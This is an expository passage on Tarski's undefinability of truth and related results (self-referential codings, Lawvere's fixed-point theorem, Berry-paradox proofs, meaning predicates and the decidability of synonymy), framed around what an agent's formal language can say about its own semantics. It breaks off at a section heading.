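The proof is short and avoids the substitution function. It starts from a coding designed for self-reference, an idea that goes back to Saul Kripke, Solomon Feferman and Visser. To build such a coding, go through the formulas A(x) with one free variable. For each, take the next odd number m for which the sentence A(m) has no code yet, and make m the code of A(m). Give even codes to everything else. Every formula A(x) then has a number m such that A(m) has the code m, so the sentence A(m) contains the numeral of its own code.

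Next, take any admissible coding. L can define the relation Trans(x, y), which holds when x is the admissible code and y the self-referential code of the same expression. It can do so because every string is made by joining finitely many symbols, so one can rebuild it step by step under the other coding. Given ψ(x), let B(y) be ∃x(Trans(x, y) ∧ ψ(x)), and choose m so that B(m) has the self-referential code m. Call this sentence θ. It is true exactly when the expression with self-referential code m has an admissible code that satisfies ψ. That expression is θ, so θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝) holds under the admissible coding.

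Addition-only arithmetic has numerals, so its formulas can be coded in the same self-referential way. Every formula ψ(x) then has a diagonal sentence ψ(m) for a suitable numeral m, so the language cannot define its own truth under this coding, although it can under the even-odd coding. Full arithmetic cannot define its own truth under any computable coding.

### Which agent languages meet the conditions

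In *Languages with Self Reference I*, the computer scientist Donald Perlis argued that a proper treatment of beliefs and concepts depends on an agent's language being able to refer to itself, and he offered a first-order theory of quotation for this purpose. Whether a given agent's language can refer to itself depends mostly on what its variables range over.

The chess-playing agent in Rogers's example fails the first condition if its domain consists of 64 squares and 32 pieces. L has infinitely many formulas, since one can always form φ ∧ φ, but there are only 96 objects to code them. The agent cannot state general facts about its semantic map S because it has too few names for its formulas, and Tarski's argument does not apply. A program can still compute S on the sentences of L by checking each quantifier against the 96 objects.

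Letting sentences share codes doesn't help. If all true sentences had one square as their code and all false sentences had another, "x is the first square" would satisfy the T-schema, but nobody could recover a sentence from its code. One could also code only a few short sentences. If every object has a name, a long formula can then define truth for these sentences by listing the codes of the true ones. A sentence that uses this formula to deny its own truth is not among them.

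The obstacle is the finite domain. Finite memory is not a problem, because a laptop with limited memory can prove theorems in PA, whose variables range over all numbers. A designer can remove the obstacle by adding all finite strings of symbols to the chess agent's domain and giving L a symbol for joining two strings. Quine showed in 1946 that such a language can define everything that arithmetic can. The extended language meets both conditions, so the extension that lets the agent describe its formulas also makes Tarski's theorem apply to its language.

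A basic database query language has the same limitation as the chess agent's language. Its core is first-order logic with variables that range over the finitely many values stored in the tables. A database can store some of its own queries, for example by giving each part of a formula a row that points to the next part. But a query in the core language returns only values that are already in the tables. Putting a query's name into the query usually produces a new formula that has no row, so sub is not definable.

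The core language is also too weak to evaluate the queries it does store. The formula 0 = 0 with a chain of n negation signs in front is true exactly when n is even, but no single first-order query can determine whether n is even for chains of every length. Recursion, which many practical query languages provide, solves this problem, but fixing the shortage of names requires variables that range over all strings or all numbers.

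L meets the conditions if it contains arithmetic, that is, if it has 0, ′, + and × with their usual meaning on the natural numbers. It can also have further symbols, say for the positions of physical objects, because these get codes like any other symbol and sub remains computable. If the domain contains things other than numbers, L also needs a formula that picks out the numbers, so that it can restrict its quantifiers to them.

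An agent that reasons about the real numbers shows why this formula matters. If its language has only + and ×, it cannot define "x is a whole number", and Tarski found a procedure that decides all of its sentences. No language with such a procedure can define the joining of strings, whatever the coding. If it could, we could decide every statement about strings by translating it into the language and running the procedure. But by Quine's result, statements about strings include all of arithmetic, which no program can decide.

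## Deriving a contradiction from a truth predicate

If an agent's language L contains arithmetic, every formula ψ(x) of L has a diagonal sentence θ, meaning that θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝) holds. Tarski's theorem follows in a few lines. In its semantic form, no formula of arithmetic defines truth in the standard model. In its syntactic form, no consistent theory extending Robinson arithmetic (Q) has a formula for which it proves every instance of the T-schema.

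### The two proofs

For the semantic form, suppose that a formula True(x) holds of exactly the codes of the true sentences.

1. ¬True(x) is also a formula of the language. *(Negation)*
2. It therefore has a diagonal sentence λ, so λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝) is true. *(Self-reference)*
3. Since True(x) defines truth, λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝) is true as well. *(The T-schema for all sentences, applied to λ)*
4. So True(⌜λ⌝) and ¬True(⌜λ⌝) both have the same truth value as λ. *(Lines 2 and 3)*
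5. But a sentence and its negation have opposite truth values, which is a contradiction. *(Classical logic)*

For the syntactic form, suppose that a theory T extends Q and proves the T-schema for True(x). By the diagonal lemma, T proves λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝). By assumption, it also proves λ ↔ True(⌜λ⌝). So T proves True(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝), which is a contradiction, and T is inconsistent. This proof uses the same four premises but does not require the axioms of T to be true.

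Visser (2018), in *From Tarski to Gödel*, states the syntactic form of the theorem for every theory that can interpret the weak arithmetic R. This includes theories that are not about numbers, such as set theory, where certain sets can serve as the numbers. The theorem therefore also covers an agent that reasons about sets.

The proof shows where any proposed definition of truth goes wrong. Suppose the proposed definition is ∃x PRF(x, y), which defines provability in Peano arithmetic (PA). Then λ is true exactly if PA does not prove it. If PA proved λ, λ would be false, but PA proves only truths. So λ is true and unprovable, and the proposed definition wrongly classifies it as untrue. This λ is the sentence Gödel used for his first incompleteness theorem.

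### Dropping a premise

An agent that can use only Σ₁ formulas can state that a program halts, but it has no general way to state that a program does not halt. Hetzl's result on the arithmetical hierarchy provides a Σ₁ formula that defines truth for all Σ₁ sentences, so this agent can define truth for its own language. It can also construct self-referential sentences, because the formula for substitution can be Σ₁. However, it lacks the formula ¬True(x). It can construct a diagonal sentence for True(x), but that sentence only has to be equivalent to its own truth, which causes no contradiction. Deleting the symbol ¬ from a language is not enough to remove negation, because φ → 0 = 0′ still expresses the negation of φ.

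The even-odd coding of addition-only arithmetic showed that a language without self-reference can define its own truth. Salehi (2022), in *A Reunion of Gödel, Tarski, Carnap, and Rosser*, extends the example to a language with a function symbol ν that takes the code of a sentence to the code of its negation. He starts from a coding in which putting ¬ in front of an expression with code a gives one with code 16(1 + a). He then changes the code a to 2a for true sentences and to 2a + 1 for everything else. On the new codes of sentences, ν(n) is 16n + 33 if n is even and 16n + 16 if n is odd. Addition alone can define this function, so truth remains decidable and the coding computable. "x is even" again satisfies the whole T-schema. So an agent can name all its sentences, compute their negations and still have a truth predicate, as long as it cannot define substitution.

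The third premise is the T-schema for all sentences, but the proof uses only the instance for λ. Suppose a designer adds a new symbol True to arithmetic and takes as axioms the T-schema instances for sentences that do not contain it. All these axioms are true if True(x) means "x codes a true sentence of the old language". The diagonal lemma still provides a liar sentence λ, but λ contains True, so the axioms include no instance for it. Under this interpretation λ is true, because True(x) does not hold of its code. The agent can state general facts about arithmetical truth, but not about truth in its whole language.

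The remaining premise is classical logic. Giving up the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", as intuitionistic logic does, might avoid the contradiction. Weaver (2025), in *Truth and meaningfulness*, argues that reasoning about a truth predicate that applies to its own language requires intuitionistic logic, because assuming that every meaningful sentence has a definite truth value leads to a contradiction.

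But intuitionistic logic alone does not block the syntactic proof. Let P be True(⌜λ⌝), so that the theory proves P ↔ ¬P. Assuming P gives ¬P, a contradiction, so the theory proves ¬P. The equivalence then gives P, so the theory is inconsistent. No step uses excluded middle. Weaver also restricts the T-schema to meaningful sentences and denies that we can take every grammatical sentence to be meaningful. This restriction can block the proof by excluding the instance for λ.

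A logic that keeps the whole schema must allow P ↔ ¬P without a contradiction. For example, if some sentences have no truth value, P and ¬P can both lack one, and line 5 of the semantic proof no longer applies.

### Undefinability and diagonal sentences

Many logicians find the proof of the diagonal lemma unsatisfying even though it is short. Salehi (2020), in *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma*, collects their complaints, including Vann McGee's remark that the lemma has "a rabbit-out-of-a-hat quality for everyone". Several have therefore looked for proofs of Tarski's theorem that avoid the lemma.

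Salehi proves that the semantic theorem is equivalent to the semantic diagonal lemma, which requires only that θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝) be true, not that a theory prove it. The proof above derives the theorem from the lemma. For the other direction, assume that no formula defines truth, and take any formula ψ(x). Then some sentence θ has the opposite truth value from ¬ψ(⌜θ⌝), since otherwise "x codes a sentence and ¬ψ(x)" would define truth. So θ and ψ(⌜θ⌝) have the same truth value, and θ ↔ ψ(⌜θ⌝) is true.

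In other words, a diagonal sentence for ψ(x) is a sentence for which ¬ψ(x) gives the wrong truth value when used as a definition of truth. It need not refer to itself in any interesting way. With the prime-power coding, 0 = 0 is a diagonal sentence for "x is even", because it is true and its code, 2430, is even.

If a proof advertised as free of self-reference really avoids constructing a liar sentence, Salehi's argument turns it into a new proof that diagonal sentences exist. But the proof cannot establish undefinability for a language that has no liar sentences. A single formula without a diagonal sentence refutes any claim to have proved that an agent's language cannot define its own truth. Under the even-odd coding, "x is odd" is such a formula, because no sentence is true if and only if its code is odd.

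### A proof with a fast-growing function

Salehi presents alternative proofs, including one that adapts Berry's paradox about the least number not definable in a given number of symbols and one that goes back to Henryk Kotlarski. Kotlarski's idea was to construct a function that grows faster than every definable function and to show that a truth predicate would make that function definable.

A function f is definable if some formula φ(u, v) is true of m and n exactly when f(m) = n. A function F dominates f if F(m) > f(m) for every m from some point on. For each formula α(u, v) with code at most x, there may be numbers z that make α(x, z) true, where α(x, z) is α with the numerals for x and z in place of u and v. Let F(x) be the least number greater than the smallest such z for each formula that has one. F(x) exists because only finitely many formulas have codes up to x.

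Suppose, for example, that at x = 10 the only such formulas are v = u + u, v = u × u and v + v = u. The numbers noted are 20, 100 and 5, so F(10) = 101.

F dominates every definable function. Let φ(u, v) define f, and let m be at least as large as the code of φ. Then φ is among the formulas considered at m, and f(m) is the only z that makes φ(m, z) true, so F(m) > f(m).

If a formula True(x) defined truth, F would be definable too. The definition of F is arithmetical except for the words "makes α(x, z) true". One could replace these words with a formula that applies True to the code of α(x, z), since arithmetic can define numeral substitution. F would then dominate itself, so F(m) > F(m) for large enough m, which is impossible. Therefore no formula defines truth.

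The argument contains no liar sentence. But from some m on, the formula that supposedly defines F is among the formulas covered by F(m), which produces the contradiction. Visser counts arguments by domination as a possible form of diagonalization. He found no convincing proof of Tarski's theorem that avoids self-reference in this broad sense.

Salehi notes that Kotlarski's method proves the semantic theorem but does not carry over to the syntactic one. In a non-standard model, the smallest z that makes α(m, z) true may be "infinitely large". No numeral names such a z, so no instance of the T-schema applies to α(m, z). According to Visser, the method does work for theories that prove the uniform version of the schema, "for every z, α(z) is true if and only if α(z)", because this single statement also covers infinitely large values of z.

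For theories, the syntactic form of Tarski's theorem gives only a weaker form of the diagonal lemma. Suppose that T is inconsistent with the T-schema for ¬ψ(x). A proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many instances, say those for the sentences A₁, …, Aₖ. So T proves that at least one of these instances fails, which means that at least one Aᵢ is equivalent to ψ(⌜Aᵢ⌝). T need not prove this of any particular Aᵢ, so a proof of the syntactic theorem need not produce a specific sentence that T proves to be a liar. In *A Reunion*, Salehi shows that this weaker lemma is equivalent to the syntactic theorem, and also to versions of the incompleteness theorems of Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser.

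### Incompleteness without a second use of self-reference

Visser used Tarski's theorem to prove Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, without any further self-reference. He did not remove self-reference from Tarski's theorem, but he showed that one use of it is enough for both theorems.

Suppose PA proved its own consistency. Every consistent theory has a model, and one can carry out the standard construction of such a model inside any model M of PA. This gives an inner model M₁ of PA and a formula H(x) that defines, within M, which sentences are true in M₁. Since M₁ is also a model of PA, the same construction inside it gives a further model M₂.

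We now choose M so that no other Σ₁ sentence can be added to those true in M without contradicting PA. Every Σ₁ sentence true in M remains true in M₁, and by the choice of M no others are true in M₁, so M and M₁ agree on all Σ₁ sentences. The construction of the inner model depends only on which Σ₁ sentences are true. Carrying it out in M and in M₁ therefore gives models M₁ and M₂ that make the same sentences true.

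So a sentence φ is true in M₁ exactly if it is true in M₂, and it is true in M₂ exactly if H(⌜φ⌝) is true in M₁. M₁ is therefore a model of PA together with the whole T-schema for H(x). By Tarski's theorem there is no such model. A proof in PA of PA's consistency would thus have produced a formula that could consistently serve as a truth predicate.

### Lawvere's general form

Similar arguments appear in Cantor's theorem on infinite sets, Russell's paradox and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In 1969, F. William Lawvere traced them to one theorem: if the elements of A name all maps from A to Y, then every map from Y to itself has a fixed point, an element that the map leaves unchanged. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006) is a reprint with his later comments.

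To prove it, write E(a, x) for the value at x of the map that a names. Take any map g from Y to Y, and let h(x) = g(E(x, x)). This is a map from A to Y, so some a names it. At x = a we get

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),

so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

The theorem is mostly used to prove that something is impossible. If some map from Y to itself has no fixed point, the elements of A cannot name all maps from A to Y. For example, let A be {0, 1, 2} and Y be {0, 1}, and suppose that the three elements of A name the maps with values 011, 110 and 001. The diagonal consists of the first value of the first map, the second value of the second and the third value of the third, which are 0, 1 and 1. Swapping 0 and 1, which has no fixed point, gives 100. This map differs from each of the three named maps at that map's diagonal value.

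To obtain Tarski's theorem, let A be the natural numbers and Y the two truth values, and consider only the maps from A to Y that formulas of L define. Each such map has a name, the code of a formula that defines it. The earlier argument against a satisfaction predicate Sat(x, y) is then a case of Lawvere's calculation. If L had such a predicate, the formula ¬Sat(x, x) would define one of these maps. Negation would leave the map's value at the formula's own code unchanged, which is impossible because negation swaps the two truth values.

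If L can define substitution, it cannot define a truth predicate either. If it could, it could also define Sat(x, y) by applying True to the code of the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for y into formula number x. Lawvere's version thus separates the self-reference premise into names for formulas and substitution. Names are enough to rule out a satisfaction predicate, but ruling out a truth predicate also requires substitution. This is why, under the even-odd coding, addition-only arithmetic can define truth but not satisfaction.

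The syntactic form comes from the same calculation with a different Y. Lawvere treats two sentences as the same element of Y if the theory proves them equivalent. Negation then has a fixed point only if the theory proves φ ↔ ¬φ for some φ, which a consistent theory cannot do.

Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, warns that provably equivalent sentences can have different codes. For example, 0 = 0 and 0′ = 0′ are provably equivalent, but "x is 2430" holds only of the code of the first. A formula ψ(x) therefore does not generally give a map from Y to itself, so the diagonal lemma does not follow simply from applying Lawvere's theorem to ψ. Proving the lemma still requires the separate argument about codes and substitution. Negation does give a map from Y to itself, because equivalent sentences have equivalent negations.

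Higuchi also shows that the contradiction depends on which maps one counts. If all functions between two sets count, the elements of a non-empty A can name every map from A to Y only if Y has exactly one element. For computable functions, it matters whether they must always return a value. No program that always halts can evaluate every computable function with values 0 and 1, because swapping the values on its diagonal gives a computable function that it misses. But a universal program can run every program, including those that never halt. The program that swaps the diagonal values then runs forever when given its own number. If we count "no output" as a third value, swapping 0 and 1 leaves it unchanged, so the swap has a fixed point and the contradiction disappears.

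### From Gödel's letter to a machine-checked proof

Gödel discovered the undefinability of truth in 1930, while working on his incompleteness theorems. He described it in a letter to John von Neumann in 1931 but never published it. Tarski's monograph on truth was presented to the Warsaw scientific society on 21 March 1931. In a footnote that Murawski quotes, Tarski recalled that this first version contained only conjectures about undefinability, based partly on his own investigations and partly on a short announcement by Gödel. He added the theorem and a sketch of its proof after the manuscript had gone to the printer, and the monograph appeared in 1933. By his account, the theorem was the only result in the book that he had not obtained earlier.

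In 2026, Saitou and Noguchi published proofs of both forms, verified by the proof checker Lean. They proved the syntactic form for consistent theories that contain IΣ₁, a part of PA with induction only for Σ₁ formulas. IΣ₁ is stronger than Q, so the machine-checked theorem covers fewer theories than the proof on paper. This doesn't affect the semantic form, because they apply the syntactic theorem to the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, which is consistent and contains IΣ₁. They have not yet verified the positive counterpart, that for each n a Σₙ formula defines truth for the Σₙ sentences.

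## Carrying the result from truth to meaning

Tarski's theorem is about truth values, but Rogers's semantic map S takes formulas to concepts over the agent's universe, such as sets of objects. To describe S, an agent's language L needs a meaning predicate, a formula Means(x, y) that holds when the formula with code x has content y. Such a predicate leads to a contradiction if the content of a formula is the set of objects it is true of, so L cannot have one, even under codings that make the truth of sentences definable. But L can have a meaning predicate if content is the formula's grammatical structure, and a program can then decide whether the predicate holds.

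### Meaning as the set of objects a formula is true of

On the classical view, as Grabmayr describes it, the meaning of an arithmetical formula is its interpretation over the natural numbers. For ∃y x = y + y, this is the set of even numbers. The variables of arithmetic range only over numbers, so L cannot refer to this set as an object. But L could describe the set through its members if it had a satisfaction predicate Sat(x, y).

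The argument used earlier for addition-only arithmetic shows that L has no such predicate. If L had one, it would also have the formula R(x), defined as ¬Sat(x, x), which is true of a formula's code exactly when that formula is not true of its own code. R has its own code r, so R would be true of r exactly when R was not true of r.

For example, suppose that "x is even" has code 40 and "x is odd" has code 42. The number 40 is even, so R is false of 40. The number 42 is not odd, so R is true of 42. The contradiction arises only when we ask whether R is true of r. The Grelling–Nelson paradox has the same form. It concerns the word "heterological", which applies to exactly those words that do not apply to themselves.

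In *Tarskian Truth Theories over Set Theory*, Enayat (2026) calls this result Tarski's undefinability of satisfaction and states it for any first-order language with a fixed interpretation and any assignment of objects to its formulas with one free variable. The objects need not be numbers, the assignment need not be computable, and different formulas may share an object. Enayat learned the proof from a work by Roman Kossak, who attributes it to Jim Schmerl. The proof uses only negation and the fact that R has some object r assigned to it. It never puts a name into a formula, so L doesn't have to define substitution, and none of the conditions on codings matter.

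The theorem therefore covers languages that Tarski's theorem for sentences does not, such as addition-only arithmetic with the even-odd coding. It also covers the chess-playing agent with 96 objects, which can define truth if all its true sentences share one code and all its false sentences share another. Counting gives another reason why this agent cannot define satisfaction if every object has a name. Its formulas then define all 2⁹⁶ sets of objects, and 96 codes are too few to give each set a different one.

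Enayat mentions a more surprising case from set theory. The domain consists of all finite sets built up from the empty set in finitely many steps, together with all sets of such sets. The finite sets can serve as codes of formulas, so the set of codes of true sentences is in the domain. If we name this set c, then x ∈ c defines truth for every sentence that does not contain c. Tarski's theorem still applies to the enlarged language, because its liar sentence contains c. But no object in the domain makes satisfaction definable in this way, even for formulas without c.

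Truth for sentences does not always determine satisfaction. It does in arithmetic with an ordinary coding, because every number has a numeral and n satisfies φ(x) exactly when the sentence φ(n) is true. In set theory, however, most sets have no name. To recover satisfaction from truth, Enayat first adds a constant for every set in the universe and then considers truth for sentences that contain these constants. Similarly, unless every physical object an agent reasons about has a name, a complete list of the agent's true sentences may not determine which formulas are true of which objects.

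Coding also gives formulas what Grabmayr calls a second layer of meaning. The formula "x is even" expresses a property of numbers, but it also expresses the property of being an expression with an even code. Under the even-odd coding, this second property is truth. A predicate for the second layer fails for the same reason as Sat, because the proof applies R to only one number, which is a code.

Some languages do have sets among their objects, so that Means(x, y) can relate a formula to its content directly. Suppose that L also has a symbol ∈ for membership. Consider the formula

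x is a code ∧ ¬∃y(Means(x, y) ∧ x ∈ y).

If a language can express both Means and membership, it has a formula that is true of the codes of formulas that are not true of their own codes. If the domain contains the set of these codes, that set is the formula's content. The formula's own code is then in the set if and only if it is not. So a language whose domain contains such sets cannot express both Means and membership.

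### Meaning as the one number a formula defines

A satisfaction predicate has to handle every formula with a free variable. A weaker requirement is a predicate that handles only descriptions of single objects. A formula names a number if it is true of that number and nothing else. For example, x + x = 0′′′′ names 2, while ∃y x = y + y names nothing. A naming predicate is a formula Names(x, y) that holds when the formula with code x names y.

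This too is impossible, and the proof uses Berry's paradox. Serény's *Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems* gives a version in English, "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". The phrase has eighteen syllables, so it appears to name a number that no phrase that short can name. Dean's *Incompleteness via paradox and completeness* traces the use of the paradox in logic to Abraham Robinson, who proved Tarski's theorem with it in 1963.

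Salehi presents the proof with an explicit count of symbols. He assumes a truth predicate and uses it to define naming: φ names n if the sentence ∀z(φ(z) ↔ z = n) is true. The rest of his argument uses only the naming relation, so we can start from Names instead of a truth predicate. We build variables from one letter and a repeated mark, and count each mark as a symbol, so there are only finitely many formulas of each length.

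1. Let Short(y, z) be a formula that holds when some formula with fewer than z symbols names y. L can write it with Names and a formula for length.
2. Let Berry(y, z) be ¬Short(y, z) ∧ ∀w < y Short(w, z). It holds when y is the least number that no formula with fewer than z symbols names. Let ℓ be the number of symbols in Berry(y, z).
3. Let B(y) be ∃z(z = 6 × ℓ ∧ Berry(y, z)), with numerals for 6 and ℓ.
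4. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than 6ℓ symbols, and each names at most one number. So some numbers have no name this short. Let b be the least of them. B(y) is true of b and of nothing else, so B names b.
5. By Salehi's count, B has 24 + 5ℓ symbols. This is less than 6ℓ once ℓ exceeds 24, which it easily does, because Berry(y, z) contains the whole naming predicate twice. So B is one of the formulas with fewer than 6ℓ symbols, none of which names b. This is a contradiction.

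If ℓ is 1000, for example, B has 5024 symbols and describes the least number without a name of fewer than 6000 symbols. In Salehi's notation 3 is 1 + (1 + (1)), and the numeral for m has 4m − 3 symbols. Writing out the numeral for 6000 would take 23,997 symbols and make B too long. Writing 6 × 1000 takes only about 4000. (Salehi's total is slightly too low, because he counts 17 symbols for the numeral 6, which has 21. The proof only needs the length to grow like 5ℓ while the bound grows like 6ℓ.)

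This argument requires more of the coding than the satisfaction argument does, since L must be able to define the length of a formula from its code. If L can also define the function that takes the code of φ to the code of φ ∧ x = 0, there is a shorter proof. The formula φ ∧ x = 0 names 0 if φ is true and names nothing if φ is false. A naming predicate would therefore give L a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

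A program can evaluate any term built from 0, ′, + and ×, such as (0′′ × 0′′)′, which denotes 5. Arithmetic can therefore define the relation between the codes of these terms and their values. The difficulty begins when the language can form terms from descriptions. Dean recounts an argument that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published in 1939 about terms of the form μy φ(y), which denote the least number y that satisfies φ (or 0 if there is none).

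Suppose the language can define the evaluation function, which takes the code of each closed term to its value. Because of μ, every function the language can define is also the value of some term. So there is a term A(x) whose value at m is one more than the value of term number m applied to m. Let k be the code of A(x). Then the value of A(k) is one more than the value of A(k), which is impossible. Adding one has the same role here as negation in the liar sentence. Without μ, a formula still defines the evaluation function but no term does, so the language has no such term A(x).

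An agent can also express a weaker relation, provable naming. Serény counts φ as a name of n in a theory T if T proves ∀x(φ(x) ↔ x = n). For Peano arithmetic (PA), this relation is definable because provability is. Berry's argument then yields an unprovable truth instead of a contradiction. For a suitably large t, let n be the least number that no formula with fewer than t symbols provably names. The sentence that states this about n is true. If PA proved it, the formula expressing this description would provably name n. But that formula has fewer than t symbols, which contradicts the choice of n, so PA does not prove the sentence. George Boolos published this proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1989.

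Serény obtains Tarski's theorem by taking T to be the set of all true sentences, so a sentence is provable from T exactly when it is true. An agent that reasons in PA can thus express which descriptions it can prove to name a given number, but not which descriptions actually name it.

In arithmetic, the limit on length is essential. Every number has a numeral, so "the least number without a name" describes nothing. No limit is needed for the ordinals of set theory, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. There are uncountably many ordinals but only countably many formulas, so some ordinals have no name of any length.

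Horsten (2004), in *A Note Concerning the Notion of Satisfiability*, turned this into a theorem about a new symbol for satisfaction. He added the symbol to the language of standard set theory and defined an object as definable if some formula is true of it and of nothing else. He then adopted a single rule. If the theory proves that exactly one object satisfies φ, one may infer that this object is definable. The theory proves that some ordinal is not definable, and therefore that there is a least such ordinal. It thus proves that exactly one object satisfies the formula for "the least undefinable ordinal". By the rule, that ordinal is also definable, so the theory is inconsistent.

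The rule is much weaker than the T-schema and does not specify how satisfaction interacts with negation or the quantifiers. A designer who adds a satisfaction symbol to a set-theoretic agent's language must give up even this rule or restrict the other axioms. Horsten points out that the argument fails if the axiom schemes of set theory do not cover formulas with the new symbol.

The proof also depends on classical logic at a point where the argument from ¬Sat(x, x) does not. A participant in *Paradox on Ordinals and Human Mind*, a thread on a foundations of mathematics mailing list, noted that in intuitionistic logic "not all ordinals are definable" does not imply "there is a least undefinable ordinal".

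### Meaning as a truth condition

Many philosophers identify the meaning of a sentence with its truth condition, which is what has to be the case for the sentence to be true. For example, "The white king is in check" expresses a condition that some chess positions meet, and the sentence is true if the current position meets it. This account involves two relations: Means(x, p), which holds when the sentence with code x expresses the condition p, and Obtains(p), which holds when things are as p requires.

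If L can express both, it can define

True(x): ∃p(Means(x, p) ∧ Obtains(p)).

This formula satisfies the T-schema as long as each sentence φ of L has exactly one content, and that content obtains if and only if φ. If φ holds, its content obtains, so True(⌜φ⌝) holds. If True(⌜φ⌝) holds, some content of φ obtains. Since φ has only one content, φ holds. By Tarski's theorem, a language that contains arithmetic and has an ordinary coding cannot express both relations.

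The theorem alone does not determine which of Means and Obtains L cannot define. Let the content of a sentence be the number 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Then Obtains(p) is the formula p = 0′, and L cannot define Means. Now let the content of a sentence be its own code. Then Means(x, p) is the formula x = p, and L cannot define Obtains. Both choices meet the conditions above, so the theorem applies to both.

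Which relation is missing depends on what the contents are. Suppose they are sets of possible worlds, so that a sentence means the set of worlds in which it is true. Then p obtains if the actual world is a member of p. L can express this if it has a symbol for membership and a term for the actual world, even if the agent doesn't know which world that is. In that case L cannot express Means.

If L is purely mathematical, Means is missing whether or not L can express Obtains. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so all true sentences of L have the same content, the set of all worlds. L could then define truth with Means alone:

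∃p(Means(x, p) ∧ Means(⌜0 = 0⌝, p)).

The obvious way to state "whatever L proves is true" uses both relations, so it is unavailable if L lacks either one. But the difference between them matters to a designer, because an agent that lacks only Obtains could still report what each of its sentences means. A proof that L cannot state which contents obtain therefore does not settle whether L can state what its formulas mean.

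### Meaning as structure

A formula's meaning can also be finer-grained than its truth conditions. One can take it to be the formula's parse tree, which records how the formula is built from its parts. The tree of ∃y x = y + y has ∃y at the top and the equals sign below it. The equals sign branches into x and +, and + branches into two occurrences of y. As Grabmayr notes, a tree shows this structure more clearly than a string and does not depend on notation. For example, "0 = 0" and its Polish version "= 0 0" have the same tree.

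Given a computable coding of formulas and trees, a program can construct the tree of any formula from its code. The relation "y codes the tree of the formula with code x" is therefore decidable, and so definable in arithmetic. Enayat writes out a basic part of such a definition for set theory, with ¬, ∨ (or) and ∃ as the only logical signs. A formula x is an immediate part of y if y is ¬x, or x ∨ z or z ∨ x for some formula z, or ∃v x for some variable v.

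This meaning predicate is harmless. It is an ordinary arithmetical formula for a computable relation, so it needs no new symbols or axioms. It relates each formula to its structure without evaluating the formula, so the diagonal arguments have no truth value to negate.

One may object that a tree of symbols is only more syntax. But we can replace each symbol in the tree with what it stands for, so that the number zero takes the place of "0" and the operation of addition takes the place of "+". Since L has only finitely many basic symbols apart from variables, a finite list gives all these replacements. A chess agent whose domain includes strings can even state the list for its names as a single formula,

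(x = ⌜k⌝ ∧ y = k) ∨ (x = ⌜q⌝ ∧ y = q) ∨ …,

where k and q are its names for the white king and the white queen. So the agent can express what its basic names refer to and how its sentences are built from their parts. This is a substantial part of its semantics, and Tarski's theorem does not exclude it.

Here the missing relation is Obtains. For trees without quantifiers, a program can compute from the bottom up whether the content obtains. For trees with quantifiers, the earlier results on the arithmetical hierarchy show that for each level n, some Σₙ formula defines which contents of Σₙ sentences obtain. No single formula covers all levels. Azriel Levy proved a similar level-by-level result for set theory, and Enayat reviews it.

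Parse trees are harmless only under an ordinary coding. Full arithmetic can define truth under the even-odd coding, but it cannot define the parse tree of a formula under that coding. If it could, it could also define the translation from even-odd codes to ordinary ones, and therefore define truth under an ordinary coding, which is impossible.

### The bridge from meaning to truth

A proof that L cannot express what its formulas mean therefore needs a bridge principle that the content of a sentence and the facts together determine whether the sentence is true, and that L can express both. The proof assumes that L can express contents only to refute that assumption, but the rest of the principle needs its own argument.

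Contents can be too coarse for the principle. Suppose the content of a sentence is just its subject matter, the collection of things it mentions. Then 0 = 0 and ¬0 = 0 have the same content, because both mention only the number 0, although one is true and the other false. So a predicate for subject matter does not yield a truth predicate, however much L can express about the facts. Parse trees contain enough information to fix truth, but they also fail the principle, because L cannot express which of them obtain.

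The principle also requires every sentence of L to have a content. Interpreted languages meet this requirement, since each of their sentences is true or false by definition. Someone who denies that every grammatical sentence is meaningful, as Weaver does, can reject the principle for the liar sentence. Even if the principle is true, proving that a theory with new symbols for Means and Obtains is inconsistent requires the theory itself to prove, for each sentence φ, that φ has a content that obtains if and only if φ.

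Rogers's map assigns each formula a set as its content. If L has these sets in its domain, a proof needs the assumption that L can express membership, which then takes the place of Obtains. If L's variables range only over numbers or chess pieces, no formula Means(x, y) can have a set as its second argument. Such a language could describe the contents of its formulas only through their members. That would require a satisfaction predicate, which the argument from ¬Sat(x, x) rules out.

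## Testing whether sameness of meaning is decidable

An agent that cannot express what its formulas mean may still be able to tell whether two of them mean the same. It could need to do this when, for example, a helper reports a result in different words. Sameness of meaning, or synonymy, is a relation between formulas, so the agent can discuss it in L using only their codes, even if their contents are not in L's domain. Whether a program can decide the relation depends on what counts as the same meaning.

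### Logical equivalence

Two sentences are logically equivalent if they have the same truth value under every interpretation of their non-logical symbols. A sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation. So φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when φ ↔ ψ is valid, and φ is valid exactly when it is equivalent to 0 = 0. A program that decided either equivalence or validity could therefore be used to decide the other.

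Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program decides validity. The halting set K gives a short proof. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has only seven axioms, so we can join them into one sentence A. Let κ(n) again express that program n halts on input n. Like Peano arithmetic (PA), Q proves κ(n) exactly when n is in K, so A → κ(n) is valid exactly when n is in K. A program that could determine whether this sentence is equivalent to 0 = 0 would therefore decide K.

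A program can still list all the equivalent pairs. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every valid sentence has a proof, so the program can search through all proofs and list the pair φ, ψ whenever a proof ends in φ ↔ ψ. An agent that searches this way will eventually find a proof if two sentences are equivalent, but it may search forever if they are not.

An agent that reasons in PA might prefer a coarser relation, which holds when PA proves φ ↔ ψ. This relation is also undecidable, because PA proves φ exactly when it proves φ ↔ (0 = 0). But arithmetic can define both relations the way it defines provability, so L can express that two sentences are equivalent even though no program can always determine whether they are.

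### The same truth value

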